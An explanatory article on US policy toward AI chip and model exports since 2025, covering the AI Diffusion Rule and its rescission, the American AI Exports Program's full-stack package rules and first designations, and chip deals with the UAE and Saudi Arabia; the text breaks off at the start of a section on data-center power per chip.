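# US full-stack AI export packages and allied supply-chain pacts since 2025

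## From capping AI chip exports to promoting them

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Officials first wanted to keep those chips from China's military, and later also wanted to influence where anyone could build the largest AI systems. In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a regulation that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation.

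Washington has since put much of its effort into promoting AI exports. It has approved large chip sales to the Gulf states and set up a federal program for "full-stack" packages, which combine AI hardware, data services, models, security and applications for sale to a foreign buyer. It has also gathered partner governments in a supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. The old regulation stayed on the books until November 2026, so the government's stated policy on AI exports did not match the text of the law for a year and a half.

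### Chips, data centers and weights

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a modern AI model. Analysts usually count these chips in "H100 equivalents", after the H100, which the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022, although newer chips are much faster. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centers, facilities that hold racks of networked servers, storage and networking equipment.

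To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of data through it while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave the fullest official account of why weights matter to export officials in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation issued that January and usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS explained that a model's output is meaningless without trained weights. Anyone who holds the weights has the model's full abilities, can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and can copy the file and send it anywhere in moments. Developers of "closed-weight" models keep the file private and let customers use the model over the internet, while developers of "open-weight" models publish it.

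For chips, American regulators need a single number that says how powerful one is. They use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations, so the first half of the formula (2 × MacTOPS) is the speed in trillions of operations per second that manufacturers print on data sheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is multiplying. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers, the chip runs twice as fast but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for data that contains many zeros, but BIS does not count it. The strictest controls apply to data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's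 is more than three times that.

### How a license works, and why it reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power to control exports. Under that law, the department keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country, according to a decision on the Diffusion Rule by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

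An exporter first finds the item's code on the list, which is 3A090.a for the strongest data center chips. The exporter then checks whether that code requires a license for the country, buyer and intended use, and whether a standing exception applies. If a license is required and no exception applies, the company applies to BIS, which consults other departments and decides under a published policy. That policy may set a "presumption of approval," meaning BIS grants the license unless it finds a problem with the deal, or a "presumption of denial," meaning it normally refuses.

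A license can also come with conditions. A January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security rule required buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and required an independent laboratory to check the capabilities of every shipment before it left the United States. Applicants also had to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips made abroad. Without it, the controls would achieve little. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, and a finished chip can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived plain-text copy of the regulation, states that a foreign-made chip comes under American law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software,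 or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment there, is the product of such technology. American tools and design software are so common in chipmaking that the two tests together cover almost any advanced AI chip made outside China, whoever designed it.

The rule also has a geographic condition. Before 2025, it was met when a foreign-made AI chip was headed for certain groups of countries, or for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule changed the destination to "worldwide". This coverage gives BIS jurisdiction over the chip, but a separate provision determines which sales need a license. That distinction determines what was left of the Diffusion Rule at the end of 2026.

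### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS imposed its first controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later it added license requirements for exports to other countries it considered risky, including the Gulf states and much of Central Asia, and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operated. Buyers in India, Poland or Brazil could generally still order as many chips as they wanted.

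Two things about this troubled the Bureau of Industry and Security. Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. And no rule governed where the very large clusters of chips that train the most capable models would go up. Its answer, published on 15 January 2025, was a license requirement for advanced chips going to any country in the world, with exceptions that depended on how far Washington trusted the destination. In effect this made three tiers:

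- **Close allies.** Eighteen foreign partners, among them Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying without a license so long as the buyer signed a certificate on how it would use the chips. The buyer's headquarters mattered as well as its address: the French subsidiary of an Emirati company did not qualify.
- **Arms-embargoed countries.** For China, Russia and the others in this group (Country Group D:5 in the regulations, plus Macau) the existing near-ban continued.
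- **Everyone else.** This middle tier took in about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Small orders needed no license. BIS would presume approval for larger ones until the country reached a fixed total, and after that it would refuse.

The total was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. Divide by 15,800 and it comes to 50,000 H100s, the same figure that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, give in their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The other allowances convert in the same way:

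| Allowance for the middle tier | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027, under license | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 100,000 |
| One nationally approved data center operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
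| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

The last two rows show that "cap" is slightly misleading. By 2027 a single approved operator could have held more than six times the national limit, several such operators could have worked in one country, and none of their chips would have counted against that limit. BIS said it wanted to push buyers toward approved status and the security terms that came with it. It set the operators' allowances about a year, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

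A company headquartered in an allied country could be approved as a "universal" validated end user, which let it build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group on one authorization. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Other companies could apply for "national" status one country at a time, but approval depended on an arrangement between their government and Washington.

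The terms for both were demanding. Data centers had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows. Operators had to vet staff for past work with the Chinese government and report their chip counts to BIS twice a year. In the national program, they also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country (BIS suggested timing signals to nearby servers). Nearly all of these terms guarded against theft or diversion, which is the movement of chips or their computing power from an approved buyer to a barred one, but one clause barred uses that enable human rights abuses.

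The control on the models themselves had no precedent. BIS created a new code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, and required a license to send them anywhere in the world. That many operations would take 50,000 H100s a little over three weeks at their full theoretical speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. Companies from allied countries were exempt and could store such weights in any country outside the embargoed group, provided the facility met the security terms. For everyone else, BIS would presume denial. A second foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that a foreign developer had trained abroad on covered chips.

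The rule exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model when one at least as good could be downloaded. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. BIS gave mostly security reasons for the control, but it also wrote that a staged release would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights spread. The rule's requirements for companies covered storage, access and location, but did not include testing a model for dangerous behavior before exporting it.

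### The objections, and the turn to promotion

The Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publication, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and most of the four months in between fell under the new administration.

Industry used the time to lobby against the rule. Nvidia argued that it would squander an American lead without making the country safer. The software company Oracle wanted Washington to "flood the zone" with American products. Cloud companies had a practical reason to object, because customers in many countries want their data held nearby and the rule limited how much an American provider could build for them.

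Governments minded their ranking at least as much as the limits on chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that India and Israel complained about being placed in the middle tier. The list of close allies included ten European Union member states but left out seventeen, among them Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission objected publicly on the day the rule came out. The limit of 50,000 H100s was more than many middle-tier countries were likely to buy, but the rule publicly ranked some governments that considered themselves close American partners below the top tier. It did not state how a country could move up.

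Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing five days before the announcement, wanted to keep a tiered system and repair it. They would have let in more allies, given India a bigger allowance and scrapped the 7 percent limit, but they thought the license-free allowance of 1,700 chips was far too generous because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and claim it for each one. They saw the rule as a compromise between keeping control of the technology, promoting American products and using chips as leverage over other governments. They warned that repealing it without a replacement would promote American products at the expense of the other two aims.

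On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. It cited "burdensome" regulatory requirements (as the risk-data company Kharon reported) and harm to relations with the dozens of countries the rule had placed in a second tier. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's running commentary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, promised a formal notice of rescission and said a replacement would follow. That week, President Trump was in the Gulf announcing chip and data center agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

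America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, argued that other countries will want AI whatever Washington does, and will turn to America's rivals if the United States does not supply it. The plan therefore called for exporting the whole range of American AI technology (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American-led AI alliance. The Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to propose full-stack packages, and the government's export-finance and development agencies were to help close deals that met American security requirements. Executive Order 14320, signed the same day, set up the program.

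The plan offered partners American technology but still supported export controls. It recommended exploring ways for chips to report their location, so that officials could spot smuggling. It also urged allies to match American controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell to a customer what the United States had refused to sell. If persuasion failed, it proposed using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs to make them comply. The plan was a policy statement and changed no regulation, so the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, remained in the rulebook.

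### Eighteen months of a rule nobody enforced

The May 2025 announcement changed how BIS would treat violations but left the text of the rule in place, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies therefore had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring the rule. In most cases the risk was probably small. A seller shipping H100s to Warsaw, for example, was breaking the letter of a rule that the government had publicly disowned.

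Since November 2023, a separate provision had required a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in, say, Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule narrowed that provision to a weaker class of chips because its new worldwide license requirement would cover the strongest ones. With BIS no longer enforcing the worldwide requirement, the regulations could be read as leaving sales of the best chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad without a working license requirement, even though the 2023 provision had been written to control those sales.

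BIS first tried to revise the rules on 26 February 2026, when it sent the White House budget office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The stated plan was to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and then issue a "more streamlined framework" for secure exports. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), so the law did not change.

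On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese subsidiaries. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the 2023 requirement remained fully in force. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, thinks BIS's non-enforcement announcement a year earlier had, in effect, already restored that requirement. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define the term, which probably left some operators unsure whether they qualified.

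The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS said it had never enforced the rule. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, the country totals and the exception for close allies, and restored the older license requirements for the embargoed countries and the groups added in 2023. Most of the 2026 rule concerns new limits on overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and on chip sales to countries with a high risk of diversion.

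Two pieces survived, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. One is an exception that keeps supply chains moving by letting private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. An AI chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in India therefore remains under American jurisdiction, though its destination alone no longer triggers a license requirement. BIS can attach new conditions to such chips without first extending its authority over them, as it has done with its new worldwide limits on data centers.

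BIS dropped the control on AI model weights, entry 4E091, before anyone had to comply with it. The Commerce Control List now has no entry written for model weights, however much computing power was used to train the model. A company selling a full-stack package therefore faces no license requirement designed specifically for keeping a copy of its best model in the buyer's country.

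## How the American AI Exports Program works

The International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that helps American companies sell abroad, runs the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies propose full-stack packages. The Secretary of Commerce designates the packages he considers good for the national interest, and American trade officials then offer them to foreign buyers. Designation does not lift any export control on what a package contains, and BIS, another part of the department, still decides which AI exports need the government's permission.

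The program has officially been called the American SI Exports Program since autumn 2026. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, without changing its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. By October the National AI Center, the office that receives proposals, had a web page under its new name, *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026). The documents that set the program's rules all predate the change and use "AI".

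### From the executive order to the call for proposals

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the program, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department launched it on 21 October, the ninetieth day. Beyond promoting sales, the order called for worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models", in a passage CyberScoop quoted.

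The order had already set much of the program's design, according to ITA's summary in the Federal Register. Proposals had to come from industry-led consortia, cover the full stack, and name target countries or regions. They also had to explain who would build, own and operate any data centers, list the federal help the companies wanted, and comply with export controls and the rules on American investment abroad.

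The order also directed the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee of agencies under the Secretary of State, to coordinate federal financing for the chosen packages. The tools include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which can cover losses if, for example, a foreign government seizes a project. Most of these tools belong to the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad. The order directed the committee's members to use these tools "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

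Before inviting proposals, the International Trade Administration (ITA) published a request for information in late October 2025, with 28 questions for companies and the public. Comments were due on 28 November, but ITA extended the deadline after industry asked for more time, according to its *Press Releases*. The request drew 238 comments.

ITA asked whether each consortium should have a lead company, when to admit a foreign country's "national champion", and whether to encourage "modularity", meaning packages that can be taken apart and recombined. All three ideas ended up in the program in some form. ITA also asked about a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries or companies, but the call for proposals did not include it. That status would have brought back a ranking of foreign partners, the feature of the Diffusion Rule that many governments had disliked most.

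In March 2026 Commerce said it would accept two kinds of consortium (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). A "pre-set" consortium has a complete package ready to sell to any suitable buyer. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a specific opportunity and supplies only the layers that the deal needs. The call for proposals opened on 1 April (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026) and closed on 30 June, but it covered only pre-set consortia.

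### What a package must contain, and who may supply it

The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which the Federal Register published on 10 April. A package must have five layers, and the ownership rules differ by layer.

| Layer | What it includes | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | 51 percent US content creates a presumption in the package's favor; the largest supplier is normally American |
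| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | No members from a "country of concern" |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled, with an exception for open-weight models |
| 4. Security | Security and cybersecurity for the models and systems | No members from a country of concern |
| 5. Applications | Software for a sector or task, such as healthcare, education or defense | No members from a country of concern |

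ITA said it would interpret the layers "expansively". A consortium must be able to supply all five, but a particular customer can buy fewer.

The companies need not form a joint venture or adopt any other particular legal structure. The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value must be a member of the consortium. A company can join several consortia. It can also cover several layers, and there is no minimum number of members, so a single large company could in principle offer a whole package.

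Every consortium has an "anchor member" that submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad. It cannot have a foreign parent, so the American subsidiary of a Japanese or Emirati group could join a consortium but not lead one.

If at least 51 percent of the value of the hardware layer is US content, Commerce presumes that the package meets the content part of its national interest test. US content means value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and services "associated with the manufacturing". A company's nationality therefore matters less than where its factories are. This can make the threshold harder to meet, because the most valuable part of an AI data center is often a chip made in Taiwan.

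Suppose a package has $100 million of hardware (the figures here are invented). Chips made in Taiwan account for $60 million, with 10 percent US content. Servers and networking equipment from American factories make up the rest, with 80 percent US content. The American share is $6 million plus $32 million, or 38 percent, which is below the required share. If the same chips came from a factory in Arizona and had 50 percent US content, the American share would rise to 62 percent. The share depends heavily on whether the cost of designing a chip in California counts as a service associated with its manufacture, which the notice does not make clear.

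The 51 percent figure is best understood as a strong preference. The notice states that a proposal below it "is not automatically disqualified", and ITA can ask the consortium to adjust the package. A proposal above 51 percent is not automatically approved either.

For a closed-weight model to go into an export package, the company that owns its intellectual property must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled. A foreign developer's open-weight model can be included if a qualifying American company handles deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. The French company Mistral, for example, could normally qualify only with an open-weight model.

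The notice bars models "developed by" companies from countries of concern, so open-weight models from Chinese developers cannot qualify. It is unclear whether an American company could qualify with a model it made by further training a Chinese open-weight model, because the notice sets no threshold for how much later work by someone else makes a model a different one.

The notice takes its list of countries of concern from the defense authorization act for 2026. China is on the list, and the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) notes that this includes Hong Kong and Macau. A company is ineligible if it is incorporated or based in a listed country, or if that country's government, companies or citizens hold a majority stake in it. The ban covers consortium members, subcontractors and local partners in the buyer's country. Simpson Thacher sees the "(near total)" exclusion of Chinese technology and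 companies as the center of the eligibility rules.

The word "near" probably matters most for hardware. Applicants must disclose any hardware-layer products from companies in countries of concern, which suggests that not all such products are forbidden. A consortium may therefore be able to buy ordinary Chinese parts, such as cables or power supplies, from an outside vendor. But a vendor can be hard to distinguish from a subcontractor, so a cautious applicant would ask ITA before relying on the distinction.

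**National champions.** Companies from other foreign countries can join a consortium, but they normally cannot be the largest hardware supplier or provide a closed model. Commerce can make an exception for a "National Champion Enterprise" if it decides, after consulting other departments, that the company's participation serves the American national interest. The exception covers only packages for the company's home country. With an exception, a French developer's closed model could go into a package for France but not one for Morocco.

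This lets a government include a domestic company in its national AI system, but prevents the program from helping that company compete with American developers in other markets.

### How Commerce chooses

Each proposal had to name at least one target country or region and the foreign competitors there, but not a buyer. ITA wrote that the case for a package would generally be stronger where demand already existed and where American support could sway a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. ITA could still designate packages for any other market, which critics of the program's design see as a way to subsidize sales that would happen anyway.

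The Secretary of Commerce decides which proposals to accept, in consultation with the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The program has no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. Officials consider whether a package complies with the program's rules, whether it advances the aims of the executive order, what national security risks it carries, and how good its cybersecurity is. They can weigh these factors differently for each proposal. A rejected consortium can revise its proposal and resubmit it.

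An open-ended test like this suits a program meant to offer many packages. It also makes the decisions hard for outsiders to check, since two similar proposals can get different answers even when everyone follows the rules.

### What applicants must promise on security, data and end users

Applicants had to describe their "privacy and security measures" and name the American cybersecurity standards those measures would meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". The notice gives two examples from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing risk, and Special Publication 800-53B sets baseline security controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. ITA did not specify which level a package should meet.

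The program's security requirements are much less strict than those of the Diffusion Rule, which required approved data center operators to meet a fixed standard and get outside certification every year. Applicants to the program write their own security plan, and officials evaluate it once. The notice does not require outside audits after designation.

A package must include a data layer, and the applicant must describe how it will protect privacy. But no provision covers where a customer's data must stay or whether the American supplier can see it, so buyer and seller would have to settle those points in a contract.

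Applicants had to identify any "items, destinations, end uses, end users, or technical features" that might trigger export controls and describe how they would comply. Because a pre-set consortium may not have a customer yet, ITA accepted preliminary information and let applicants omit any end user they could not yet identify.

The main check on a buyer therefore comes later, when the consortium applies to BIS for a license. If the sale needs no license, the notice does not require the consortium to identify its customer to the program at any later point. Officials would know the customer if they had introduced the two sides, but a consortium can also find customers by itself. None of the security terms requires a developer to test how its model behaves.

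### What designation gives, and what it does not

Designation puts a package on a public menu that American officials promote abroad. The consortium then gets one or more of four kinds of help, when officials judge that giving it is in the American interest:

- introductions to foreign governments, and advocacy for the consortium when it competes for a particular deal
- a place at the program's events
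- priority when BIS reviews license applications for a particular sale
- priority referral to the agencies that provide federal financing

Under the notice, designation does not guarantee a license, financing, any particular form of advocacy, or a customer. Commerce can also support a rival consortium, or an American company outside the program, seeking the same deal.

The order referred to "priority access" to federal financing, and Commerce's March announcement used similar language, but the April notice offers only "priority routing" for referrals. Each lending agency still applies its own legal limits and credit standards, so a consortium that wants a loan from the Export-Import Bank has to qualify like any other borrower, although its application should reach the right office sooner.

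The value of priority license review depends on where the buyer is. With the Diffusion Rule gone, a consortium would not normally need a license to sell chips to India or Poland, so faster review is of little use there. It could be very useful in the Gulf states, where large chip sales do need licenses and a delay can leave an expensive data center empty. It helps least with exporting models, because BIS has dropped its control on model weights.

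The help with foreign governments may therefore be the most widely useful part of the program. A large company such as Microsoft already has access to ministers in many countries, but a smaller company may not. An introduction from an American embassy could help the smaller company more than a place in the license queue.

### The first 33 packages

The International Trade Administration (ITA) received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had planned to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 days after that. On that timetable, a complete application received on 30 June would have had a decision by about 20 September. Commerce announced the first designations on 16 November.

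Commerce chose 33 packages from 78 applications, or 42 percent. It is unclear how many of the other 45 it rejected and how many it was still considering. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, since several lead more than one. They include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that describes its business as "Sovereign SI Infrastructure", announced the same day that it was another leader. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, confirmed its place three days later.

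None of these six is mainly a chipmaker. That fits the program's design, because the leader must assemble and deliver a working system in several countries. Companies that already sell software or cloud services to foreign governments have experience doing this.

Salesforce's package shows how loosely "full-stack" can apply. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, described most of its parts, which match the required layers as follows:

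1. **Hardware and infrastructure.** The package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on American infrastructure. The notice counts cloud services as part of this layer, so a customer could rent computing power without ever taking delivery of a chip.
2. **Data.** Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in 2025, handles data governance: keeping records accurate and controlling who can use them.
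3. **Models.** Customers can use Salesforce's own xGen models or models from other companies. The ownership rules apply to the outside models too, so the choice would exclude Chinese ones.
4. **Security.** Salesforce must have described its security measures to win designation, but Stan's account does not cover them.
5. **Applications.** Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, runs software that carries out tasks such as answering citizens' requests or updating records.

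In a headline carried by Targeted News Service, Salesforce promises "governed data, model choice, and agents" for government services and businesses. These are largely products it already sells. The head of its government cloud business leads the bid, and the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, as Stan reports. Designation gives that business official backing and a standing place among the export packages the US government offers. A package built around a new data center would require shipping chips, powering a site and perhaps waiting for a license, yet both kinds can meet the same five-layer requirement.

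### The on-demand route

When Commerce named the 33 packages, it also announced that applications for on-demand consortia would open on 30 November 2026. This route is for companies pursuing a specific foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers the deal requires. For example, a server maker and a cloud company could apply together to equip one foreign data center without adding a model or an application.

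| | Pre-set | On-demand |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A standing offer, with no buyer needed | One specific foreign opportunity |
| Layers the consortium must offer | All five | Only those the deal requires |
| Applications | 1 April to 30 June 2026 | From 30 November 2026 |
| Who designates | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | The same |

The difference in what a customer can buy is smaller than it appears in the table, because a pre-set consortium can also sell a few layers at a time. The bigger difference is in who can get government help. A company that is strong in one layer no longer has to find partners for the other four before it applies. That requirement had favored large companies with broad product lines.

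On-demand applications should also be easier to judge in some ways, because officials can examine an actual buyer, site and competitor, whereas with a pre-set proposal they have to imagine all three. Stan reported in November that companies could apply for single deals, but in March Commerce described on-demand consortia as responses to opportunities "identified by the Program". If companies can propose their own deals, there could be many more applications than the March description implied. The April notice left the terms for on-demand applications to later guidance, so the 51 percent tests do not automatically apply to them.

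### Sales so far

By early December 2026, there was no sign that designation had led to a sale. Less than three weeks had passed since the designations, which is very little time for a government to buy a national AI system, and companies do not always announce their contracts. The Free Press Journal pointed out that the 33 consortia had gained access to government support but still had to find customers.

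Deals that Washington negotiates directly with other governments can look similar to the program's packages. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an "SI Partnership" with Qatar that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars of American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Despite the shared label, that deal is an agreement between governments to permit exports, not a customer's choice of one of the 33 packages.

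## Chip and data center agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The Qatar agreement follows a pattern that Washington set in the Gulf in May 2025. Two governments announce a broad technology partnership, companies announce projects under it, and BIS decides how many chips can ship. These steps can be months apart, and the numbers tend to shrink from one step to the next. BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so for most of this period an announced data center remained only a plan until BIS issued a license.

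### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The plan called for 10 square miles of data centers with a capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), about the output of five large nuclear reactors. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). American cloud companies would use the campus to serve the region within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, where nearly half the world's population lives.

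G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company. Under the official announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers. The announcement reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The second category could include an Emirati provider if Washington approves it.

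The announcement did not give percentages. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a 1 GW site expected to cost $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said it would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

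### Humain and the Saudi deals

Saudi Arabia's agreements of May 2025 were mostly between companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes them as part of a $600 billion economic package. The main Saudi party was Humain, a new AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The state oil company Aramco later bought 49 percent of Humain for $2.6 billion in a deal that closed around the start of November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

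Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW of data centers over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest data center chips at the time. Humain also planned to install 500 MW of equipment from Nvidia's rival AMD. SemiAnalysis valued the AMD equipment at about $10 billion.

A government agreement on AI followed in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. A White House fact sheet described the US-Saudi partnership as a memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. Companies used the visit to announce much larger plans:

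- Humain would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years (HUMAIN (2025)).
- Amazon's cloud business and Humain would "provide, deploy and manage" up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh, some of them Amazon's own design (Amazon (2025)).
- Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI would develop a Saudi data center of more than 500 MW (Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure*).

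These figures probably overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The division of work also varies from one project to the next.

| Project | Who builds it | Who runs the computing | Who is meant to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | G42 | American companies | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Emirati government and businesses, among others |
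| Riyadh "AI Zone" | Humain and Amazon | Humain and Amazon | Customers worldwide |
| Humain's data center with xAI | Humain and xAI | Not clear | xAI |

The announcements are vaguer about who will own the chips, which matters for licensing.

### What Washington licensed

Microsoft had AI chips in the UAE before either government announced the campus. The company said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (the predecessor to the H100) there. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, which Microsoft planned to ship as GB300s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 on 16-bit numbers, so the second approval covered roughly 7,500 GB300s.

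G42 and Humain received approval on 19 November 2025, six months after the first announcements. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. "Equivalent" suggests the limit applied to total computing power, so other chips could count toward it. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, saw the approvals as a regulatory precedent. Unlike Microsoft's chips, which stay with an American company, these went to two companies with close ties to Gulf governments.

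Each 35,000-chip approval exceeded the old Diffusion Rule's basic limit for a whole middle-tier country, which was 50,000 H100 equivalents. A GB300 performs about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so each approval came to about 88,000 H100 equivalents.

In May 2026, a year after the campus announcement, Al Otaiba confirmed that a first batch of Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and that more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy did not say how many chips had arrived or who received them.

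### How far 35,000 chips go toward 5 gigawatts

A data center needs power for its chips and the equipment around them, including processors, networking and usually cooling. Two published figures give a reasonable range for the total power per chip.

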